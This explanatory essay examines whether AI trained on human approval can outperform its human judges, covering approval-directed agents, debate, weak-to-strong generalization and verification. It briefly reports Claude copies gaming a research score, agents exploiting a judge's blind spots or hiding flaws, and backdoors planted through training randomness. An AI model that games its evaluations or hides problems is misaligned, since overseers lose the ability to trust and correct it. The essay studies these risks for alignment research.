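# Can an AI trained to give answers humans accept come to answer better than humans?

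## The question, and what "better than the human" means

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this first stage of training, called pretraining, it mostly just continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how models with and without later training responded to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model that had only been pretrained named the right president, but then continued with text about state governors, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar. The model with later training named the president, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

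The later training needs some signal of what a good answer is, and that signal usually comes from people. In *imitation*, people write good answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce similar ones. In *reward-based training* (technically, reinforcement learning), the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can come from *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of anyone's opinion. A program can then check the model's final answer against it. But nobody has a reference answer for how best to treat a particular patient or summarize a long document, so the score has to come from a *judge*, a person or a weaker model standing in for one, whose verdict serves as the training signal.

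*Acceptance-based reward* is any signal that rewards the model when the judge approves of its answer, whether or not the answer is true. People are slow, so developers often collect a limited number of human verdicts, train a second model to predict them, and use this "reward model" to score everything else. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement in general form. Other developers have a language model judge the answers directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a smaller, weaker model judge each solution to a mathematics problem eight times and used the share of approvals as the reward, so six approvals gave a reward of 0.75. They left the correct answers out of this reward and used them to measure how well the judge's approval tracked the truth.

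In all these schemes except the one with a recorded answer, a person or a stand-in for one either supplies the answers or approves them. So it seems that the trained model can answer no better than that person.

### Christiano's minimum

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), stated the limit in a December 2014 essay, now on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, a human, Hugh, oversees an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour, in contrast to goal-directed behaviour, where an agent picks the action it expects to bring about some outcome.

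Arthur takes an action only if the action looks good both to Arthur and to Hugh. The quality of its decisions therefore has a ceiling:

quality of decisions ≤ min(Arthur's ability, Hugh's ability)

In Christiano's chess example, Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when an optimal player would make a better one. If Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins twenty moves later, but Hugh sees only a lost queen however long he studies the board, Arthur plays something else. In the extreme case, Arthur is so much stronger than Hugh that it can predict his ratings exactly. The minimum is then Hugh's ability, and Arthur in effect does what Hugh would have told it to do.

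Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh would want such a machine. One is that it saves labour, though this doesn't raise the limit Hugh's judgment sets on Arthur's performance. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while spending his actual time on other things. There are also several ways to raise the limit. The hypothetical Hugh can think for longer than any real decision would allow, and can have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions. If he rates Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final move, billions of carefully considered decisions could add up to a player much stronger than Hugh. Finally, one approval-directed system can help Hugh oversee its more capable successor, a form of bootstrapping.

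Christiano also had a safety reason. He argues that if Arthur turns out cleverer than Hugh expected, some of the cleverness goes unused, which people can notice and correct by trial and error, whereas a clever agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem. He acknowledges that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent built to maximise Hugh's approval might find exactly those actions. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once somebody optimises for it.

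The inequality is hard to dispute as long as "Hugh's ability" stays vague. Hugh's ability to judge a chess move is very different if he glances at it, studies it for a month, or studies it with help from a chess program and a grandmaster, and the ceiling depends on which of these is meant. Christiano describes a practical version in terms of what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. When an AI is trained on real verdicts, the judge usually has much less time and understanding than that.

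### A physician and a drug interaction

A medical case illustrates the differences. A physician needs to prescribe an antidepressant for a patient who has diabetes and takes pravastatin, a common drug for lowering cholesterol. An AI recommends treatments, the physician rates each recommendation, and the ratings are the AI's reward. The physician would choose paroxetine (Paxil). But the AI has learned from many patient records that paroxetine and pravastatin raise blood sugar when taken together, although neither does so alone. The physician doesn't know about this interaction.

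Tatonetti, Denny and colleagues found the interaction by searching the side-effect reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collects, and published it in *Detecting Drug Interactions From Adverse-Event Reports* (2011). They first identified the symptoms that tend to appear in people on drugs known to disturb blood sugar, then looked for the same cluster in people taking pairs of drugs not known to do so, according to Stanford Medicine's *Dangerous side effect of common drug combination discovered by data mining* (2011). No report on this pair mentioned high blood sugar directly. To test the suspected interaction, the researchers checked hospital records. After patients began taking both drugs, blood sugar rose by an average of 19 mg/dl in 135 people without diabetes and 48 mg/dl in 104 people with diabetes. (Two fasting readings of 126 mg/dl are enough for a diagnosis of diabetes.)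 In mice raised on a fatty diet, neither drug alone had an effect, but the two together raised fasting blood sugar from about 128 to 193 mg/dl.

A physician who sees patients one at a time would have had little chance of spotting this before it was published, when no reference book contained it. The example assumes the finding is correct. Language models can now help find knowledge of the same kind. The review *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* describes how Jeong and colleagues used one to search 160,321 research abstracts for signs of dangerous drug combinations. Patient records supported 17 of the 111 candidates it found, and nine of those 17 were missing from DrugBank, a widely used drug database.

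### Three limits

The physician could be the AI's ceiling in three senses, which the phrase "human level" does not distinguish. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) separates them by sorting tasks according to how much help a person needs to supervise them.

The lowest is the **unaided answer**, what the judge would say if asked. Imitation aims to reproduce this answer. The physician writes "paroxetine", so a model trained to reproduce the physician's answers learns to write it too, whatever else it has picked up from the records. Irving and colleagues write that a model with enough examples can copy any procedure, but it cannot go beyond its examples except by removing unsystematic errors, which differ from one occasion to the next. Leike and colleagues similarly argue that copying demonstrations does not typically lead to performance far above human level, because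 a person who demonstrates a task has to know roughly how to do it well.

**Acceptance on sight** covers whatever the judge would approve once shown it. A person who could never work out how to make an oddly built robot do a backflip can still tell whether it has done one. On tasks like that, a model limited by what its judge can recognise can still do things the judge cannot, and "human level" means how well humans recognise good work. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

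Much depends on what the judge gets to see. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour. A human judge who had to approve each move might well have marked it down, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won the finished game. The ceiling in Christiano's chess example is so low because Hugh, the judge, rates moves rather than finished games. The physician is in the same position, rating the recommendation and not the patient's blood sugar three months later.

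Leike and colleagues concede that judging an answer may be no easier than producing one when there are few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no question. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, and a pharmacy has at most a few dozen antidepressants, so seeing one of them tells the judge little that the judge had not already considered. When the AI names an antidepressant other than paroxetine, the physician considers it a reasonable second choice and marks it lower than paroxetine. Approving paroxetine would be a *false acceptance*, a wrong answer that the judge approves. On this question, training the AI to give answers the physician accepts on sight therefore improves its answers no more than imitation did.

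Leike and colleagues add that judging becomes even easier if the person also asks for an explanation. This leads to the highest limit, **acceptance after argument**, which is what the judge would approve after hearing every relevant argument and counterargument. The judge may need help to find a subtle flaw in an answer, and an objection to the answer may itself rest on a mistake that someone else has to point out. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge, to bring out such points.

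In the physician's case, the AI would present the blood sugar readings of the 239 patients. A critic would object that people who need an antidepressant may gain weight or change their diet, which could raise blood sugar without any interaction between the drugs. The AI would answer that the mice ate the same diet throughout, and their blood sugar rose only when they were given both drugs. A physician who could never have found the pattern can follow this exchange and change the prescription. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue more generally in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a strong enough judge can follow arguments the judge could not have come up with.

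Irving and Askell also say that, if nothing held it back, this process would end at the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out to them, had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call a settled view of this kind reflective equilibrium. An AI that could do no better than this could outperform every living physician. It could still miss better answers, because some evidence may be impossible to put in a form the judge can check, and some judges will not change their minds however good the case. Irving and Askell doubt that removing a real person's errors would leave a perfect reasoner.

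Christiano's Hugh falls somewhere between the last two limits. He considers each action at length, which is more than a look, but in the basic version nobody tells him what he has missed. With the assistants and computers from Christiano's list, he moves towards acceptance after argument.

### Which human?

Even with the limit fixed, "better than the human" depends on which human we compare with, and humans differ widely. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Physician's Knowledge of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, asked 618 physicians in China to classify 20 pairs of drugs as not interacting, usable together with monitoring, or not to be combined. The physicians could also answer "not sure", and were asked to limit their use of reference works. They got 6.7 pairs right on average (33.4%), with individual scores from 0 to 16. For every pair in the published table, more than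 half of the physicians chose "may be used together but with monitoring". An AI that knew nothing about drugs could beat the average physician by giving that answer to all 20 questions, which would score 8.

The same physician is harder to outperform when given more time. When asked where they check interactions, 92.6% of the group named the package insert, 68.6% the internet or a mobile app, and 62.1% a clinical pharmacist. A physician who used all of these would presumably do far better than 33.4%, though the survey did not test this.

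Being better than the best expert is another standard again. Yuan and colleagues cite an American survey in which prescribers recognised 42.7% of drug combinations and another in which pharmacists correctly classified 67% of pairs, but the surveys used different questions, so their scores are hard to compare. *Knowledge and information sources of potential drug–drug interactions of healthcare professionals* reports results for several professions on a single test, given at hospitals in Buraydah, Saudi Arabia. Pharmacists averaged 7.95 correct answers, nurses 2.70, and all staff together 5. An AI that scored 6 would do better than the average member of staff but worse than the average pharmacist.

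A person with AI help is another point of comparison, and may do better than either the person or the AI alone. Researchers who study AI supervision use this comparison deliberately. In "sandwiching", which Kenton and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work, a less expert group works with a model and tries to match a more expert group, so researchers can use the experts' answers to judge whether the model helped.

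For most of the drug pairs in these surveys, whether an AI beats the human depends on the standard of comparison, because the average physician is often wrong and a reference book is usually right. Paroxetine and pravastatin were an exception before May 2011, because the average physician, the same physician with time to read the package inserts, and the best pharmacist in the country would all have approved the prescription. The people who found the interaction used a computer to search the records, and they still had to convince everyone else.

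## Learning from human answers: when a copy does better than its source

Imitation seems to leave a model the least room to improve on humans. Leike and colleagues argue that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. It may do worse, because an answer often leaves out the thinking behind it, such as an analogy with a problem from another field. The one exception they allow is that an imitator can outperform people by acting faster and more reliably, since it smooths out inconsistencies in what people do.

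### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose five people answer a set of yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. At least three of the five are then right on 83.7% of the questions:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

With 25 such people, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

A model trained on everyone's answers learns how often people give each answer. If it then gives answers in the same proportions, rather than always choosing the most common one, it will be wrong as often as they are. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model reproducing the mix of its sources' answers gets the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best source's score.

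Whether a copy does better than its source depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer as often as its learned probability suggests, and near zero it almost always picks the most probable one. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a low-temperature model says yes almost every time, which amounts to taking a majority vote. A low temperature also helps when the model learns from a single expert who knows the right answer but makes random mistakes. The right answer is still the most probable one, so the model leaves out the mistakes.

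Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three small language models on games from the website Lichess, one on players rated up to 1000, one on players up to 1300 and one on players up to 1500. (Players raise their rating by beating strong opponents.) The training text listed each game's moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did no better than the players they were trained on.

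Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but lose through occasional blunders that other weak players would not have made in the same position.

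The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that random slips alone do not explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Better players also varied less in their moves, which left less to average out, though the researchers could measure this only in common positions. They describe the whole effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

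### When everyone makes the same mistake

Now suppose that all five people share a misconception that makes them wrong on 20% of the questions, and that each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each person still scores 70% (0.8 × 0.875), but the majority now scores 78.7% instead of 83.7%, and adding more people who share the misconception can't raise it above 80%. The misconception is a *systematic error*, a mistake people make repeatedly in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it.

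The physicians surveyed in China come close to this case. Their majority vote would have been "together with monitoring" for all 20 drug pairs. That answer scores barely better than the average physician and half as well as the best one. Before 2011, physicians voting on paroxetine and pravastatin would have approved the combination, no matter how many took part.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. Developers can easily ask one model for five verdicts and take the majority, but this improves accuracy little if the verdicts tend to be wrong together. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly the errors in one model's repeated verdicts are correlated, on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was between 0.94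 and 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. Their formula for correlated votes predicted the panels' actual accuracy to within two percentage points. According to the formula, if five judges are each right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.7, the majority is right only 70.6% of the time.

Panels that mixed models from different families still weren't independent, and they also did worse than independent judges would have. The problem may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The comparison corrected for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. Combining the votes of people who have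 watched a debate also helps little if they share a blind spot.

An imitator can sometimes avoid a common misconception if the people who don't hold it write more about the subject. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so the most common written answer to a legal question may be the lawyers' answer, even if most people would get it wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with experts who wrote short paragraphs about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but a model trained on the writing of enough experts answered almost every question correctly, provided that the experts mostly wrote about what they knew.

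A model can also combine what different people know into an answer none of them had. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who leads a country and another where that person was born, while neither knows where the country's leader was born. The model got 34% of these questions right, against 20% for a method that only used which names and relations tend to occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

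This would not have helped with paroxetine and pravastatin, because nobody could have worked out the interaction from what specialists knew about each drug separately.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Abreu and colleagues used fictional facts so that their models would start with no information about the subject. But a large language model has usually learned a good deal about a subject in pretraining, and labels from a less capable teacher might be enough to get it to use that information.

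Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the person. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. To see how well the larger model could do with ideal supervision, they trained another copy of it on correct answers and called its score the ceiling.

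They summarised the result as the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between the teacher and the ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, in experiments on science questions in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher scored 90.0%, the student scored 91.5%, and a student trained on correct answers scored 93.4%. The student closed 1.5 points of the 3.4-point gap, a value of 0.44.

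Burns and colleagues found that students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was nearly as strong as they were, and almost none of it with the weakest teachers. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to acceptance-based reward, since reward models make the same prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback alone would probably work poorly for models well beyond human level.

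Better training methods can raise these figures. For chess, training in stages helped, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compared human researchers with copies of Anthropic's model Claude on a chat task, in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters taught one with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The copies of Claude then worked for five days and recovered 97%. Anthropic also reported that the copies had sometimes gamed the score in ways its researchers had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production. A method that closes the gap on one task with one pair of models may therefore do little elsewhere.

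### What the weak labels contribute

Burns and colleagues argue that a weak teacher doesn't need to teach a strong student anything new, only to show it which of its existing abilities to use. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. In line with this, on many tasks their largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly answered examples as after full training on correct answers.

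*Trust Functions* (2026) gives a more extreme example. On questions about social situations, a student model with 14 billion parameters was right 55.8% of the time before training on the task, while its teacher was right 43.6% of the time. After training on the teacher's labels, the student was right 72.2% of the time, close to the 73.4% it reached with correct labels. Averaging may explain part of this gain, because the teacher's errors are spread over several wrong options, so the right option can still be the most common label. But the student was more accurate than its teacher to begin with, so the labels may mostly have shown it what kind of answer to give.

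The teacher can pass on some knowledge as well. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. Students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. To find the source of the gain, the researchers looked at questions that either the teacher or the student trained on correct labels got right, but not both. When only the teacher was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was still right 71.9% of the time, so it must have used knowledge of its own. When only the teacher was right, that student was right 42.2% of the time, and it could only have learned those answers from the teacher.

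They also found that students gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. The link weakened but remained after they accounted for how much stronger the student was. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found a similar benefit from variety among teachers. Its labels came from the average of four weak models, and students learned more when each model had read a different debate about the question than when all four had read the same one.

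If weak labels mainly bring out existing abilities, they should work badly where pretraining has supplied little. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found this in models learning to reason through rewards. They tested three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, wrong reference answers, and rewards computed from the model's own outputs. After training on eight mathematics problems, a Qwen model that had already seen a great deal of mathematics gained 29.7 points on a standard test, while a Llama model without that background gained 10.8. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, a Qwen model learned the training problems quickly but generalised poorly.

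The Llama model reached nearly the same training reward whether its reference answers were right or mostly wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. When half or more of the answers were wrong, it scored lower on new problems. Its reasoning often did not support its final answer. Rahman and colleagues fixed this by first training a Llama model on worked examples with the reasoning written out. It then learned under all three kinds of weak supervision. Training it first on the final solutions alone did not work. So whether weak supervision is enough depends heavily on what the student learned beforehand.

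### Why the student may copy the mistakes

The student in these experiments learns by matching the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, this should produce a perfect copy of the teacher, which would recover none of the performance gap.

Suppose physicians label thousands of drug pairs as safe or dangerous and a model learns from the labels. The physicians are right about most pairs, so two rules fit almost equally well: "this pair is dangerous" and "physicians think this pair is dangerous". But they labelled paroxetine and pravastatin, a dangerous pair, as safe, which fits only the second rule. A model that learns the first rule can still flag the pair using what it has learned from patient records, while one that learns the second predicts the physicians' opinion and leaves that information unused. Training slightly favours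 the second rule, and favours it more strongly when more labels fit only that rule.

Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the training examples once. On the yes-or-no questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which a real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

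One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the yes-or-no questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The reward helped less when teacher and student were close in ability, and it made results worse on some tasks.

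Mathematical work on simpler networks has since found the same rise and fall. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, showed that with plenty of data, a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training goes on too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with the same capacity as its teacher. With enough labels, this student would become identical to the teacher, but a limited number doesn't give it enough information to copy the teacher exactly, so it can turn out better.

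*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly the average of the teachers that could have come out of the same training. This is error averaging again, with possible teachers in place of different people. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) showed that, in one idealised type of network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. The paper also identified conditions under which the student does not improve on the teacher.

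It may be harder for a model to outperform human teachers than small-model teachers. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, apparently because a small model's mistakes are hard to learn from limited data. Human mistakes should be easier to learn, since pretraining text is full of them. That text also contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, which the students could draw on. If a model knows something no person has ever written down, it would have no such examples, and Burns and colleagues expect that such knowledge could be harder to bring out.

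## Recognising an answer one could not have produced

Training a model to imitate people requires someone who can write the right answer, whereas rewarding it for answers people accept requires only a judge who can tell good answers from bad. Suppose nobody can solve a kind of puzzle, but a model solves it once in every 1,000 attempts. Human answers would contain no solutions to imitate. But if the model makes 10,000 attempts and the judge can recognise a solution, the judge will approve about ten, and training will make answers like those more common. After enough rounds, the model may solve the puzzle most of the time, even though the judge still can't solve it.

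Rewarding answers that humans recognise as correct only works if the model sometimes produces one. If its chance of success were one in a trillion per attempt, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail, and even a perfect judge would have nothing to reward.

### Hard to find, quick to check

Suppose a map has 20 towns, with roads between some of them. The puzzle is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip along the roads that visits every town exactly once. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips (19! ÷ 2, counting a trip and its reverse as one), and the roads may allow only one of them. To check a proposed trip, the judge confirms that each town appears once and that the 20 roads exist. Adding another town multiplies the number of possible trips by 20 but adds only one road to the check. Some methods are faster than trying every trip, but no known method is quick on every large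 map.

Satisfiability is a similar puzzle in logic. A formula combines many statements, and the task is to choose which are true and which are false so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by filling in the values.

Both puzzles belong to a class called *NP*. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. If the question is whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle, the evidence is the cycle itself. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given any evidence. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that some answers can be checked quickly but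 not found quickly.

The definition of NP guarantees short, checkable evidence only for "yes" answers. If a map has no Hamiltonian cycle, nobody knows of any short evidence that would always prove it. Debate can in theory settle some questions of this kind, including ones beyond NP.

A language model can learn to check answers without learning to find them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied models that score an answer by how much more probable training has made it:

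reward = β × ln(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. A higher reward means a higher probability, but the reward depends only on the ratio, so the model can score correct answers well while rarely writing them. Suppose the model's chance of writing a correct answer starts at one in a billion, and training makes each correct answer 20 times as probable while leaving the wrong answers almost unchanged. Every correct answer now scores higher than every wrong one, so the model checks answers perfectly, but its chance of writing a correct answer is still only 20 in a billion.

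Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. A model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). In the example, δ is about 3β.

The theorem shows that such a checker can exist, but not that training will produce one. To test this, the researchers took maps that each had at least one Hamiltonian cycle. For each map, they trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to score an ordering of the towns that formed a cycle higher than one that didn't. On new maps, it scored the correct ordering higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the researchers had it write cycles of its own, it never produced a correct one, even for the maps it had trained on. It could therefore be used to judge the answers of a stronger model that sometimes finds cycles, but none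 of its own attempts would have been correct enough to reward.

Even an accurate checker may depend on how an answer is worded. In other experiments, Razin and colleagues compared these models with standard reward models, which output a score directly. The standard models usually did better on paraphrased or translated answers, because they relied less on the particular words.

### Mathematics in 2026

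In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than in the worst case. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and OpenAI had a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese summary of the announcement. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around.

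In Lean, each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks the steps. That program could not have found the local smoothing proof, which mathematicians had not found in 35 years, but it could recognise a correct one. Finding a proof can take far more effort than checking it. In September, OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and they proved that solutions can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

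Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this is the intended conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that if it isn't, Lean gives no warning, and the result is a true theorem about something else. A person also has to check the written explanation, which can differ from the Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models may have found two proofs.

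Checking takes much longer without Lean. Along with local smoothing, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists have to decide what to do with the proof, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

OpenAI's third result that day was about the gap between finding an answer and checking one. Its models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed lower limit on the time any method needs to solve satisfiability problems. Finding solutions may therefore be easier than researchers had assumed, though they have yet to turn the result into faster methods. P and NP could still be different.

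A correct proof may also add little to mathematicians' understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) posted, 25 Fields medallists argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding and a stand-in for it. The computer scientist Henry Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean version of an OpenAI proof in his field gave him no understanding, and that the written paper introduced its most important idea late and without comment.

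A correct verdict on the model's answer is enough for training. If a developer rewards a model only when the proof checker Lean accepts its proof of a given statement, the reward doesn't depend on whether any person could have found the proof or can follow it.

### Is judging usually easier?

Few tasks have a proof checker. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued that judging is still easier than producing in many areas of life. He pointed out that football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. Employers also have to judge their staff's work in far less time than the work took.

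Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about three hours each on it. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers with the highest ratings.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, both accepting 1 in 16 and both rejecting 9 in 16. Reviewers can also agree because they share a systematic error. Leike claims only that the example holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which may not be the same as writing one that advances science.

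He also gives exceptions. It is easy to write your own signature, but hard to tell whether somebody else's is genuine. Answers designed to deceive the judge may be especially hard to check. For example, an attacker can plant a hidden flaw in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this trick could read the training code and miss the problem.

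John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such failures are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks at ordinary things around his house, including his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that researching any one of them in depth would usually reveal flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for these flaws when he bought the item, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them.

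Wentworth and Christiano previously argued about the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window through the hose, which draws warm outside air into the house through gaps elsewhere. The buyer feels the cold air coming from the machine but may never notice the warm air coming in. Wentworth expects that people who delegate research to AI will likewise get work with problems they don't notice, because they don't know what to pay attention to.

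He offers little evidence of how common such flaws are. One reader commenting below the essay reports instead that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever design the reader had missed. The same reader argues that almost anything can be improved with enough research, so what matters is how much research it takes to find the flaw. A buyer who has only an hour for research just needs a product that is worth the money.

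Leike and Wentworth are partly arguing about different standards. Leike wants judging to take less effort than doing the work, and buying an air conditioner meets that standard, since comparing two models is far easier than designing one. Wentworth wants the judge to notice the flaws that matter, and the buyer may not. Training an AI depends on meeting Wentworth's standard as well as Leike's, because a judge who regularly overlooks the same flaw will reward answers that contain it, however easy the judging is.

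P and NP can't settle the disagreement, because NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the evidence, and we can't learn much from it about how common such problems are. One contributor to the discussion below Wentworth's essay argues that most real problems, such as choosing a refrigerator, lie outside NP. Nobody can write down a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for a particular person's long-term values. Even a mathematical proof that it was the best wouldn't help, because the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right. Another contributor objects that this isn't a hard computational problem, because nobody can describe a calculation that would solve it even with unlimited time.

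### What people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers which kinds of research people could safely hand over to AI. He argues that work is easiest to evaluate when it aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, because researchers have to decide whether an experiment was informative and what its results mean. But experiments can show them that they are wrong, and in mathematics people are fairly good at recognising a correct proof even without a computer. Carlsmith thinks this is why scientists so often end up agreeing. Progress is slower where experiments are difficult, as in neuroscience and economics.

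Carlsmith is most worried about what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future. Researchers in these areas have no experiments or proofs to rely on, so they can only think the question through, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Some AI safety research is also conceptual, though he thinks much of the field resembles ordinary science.

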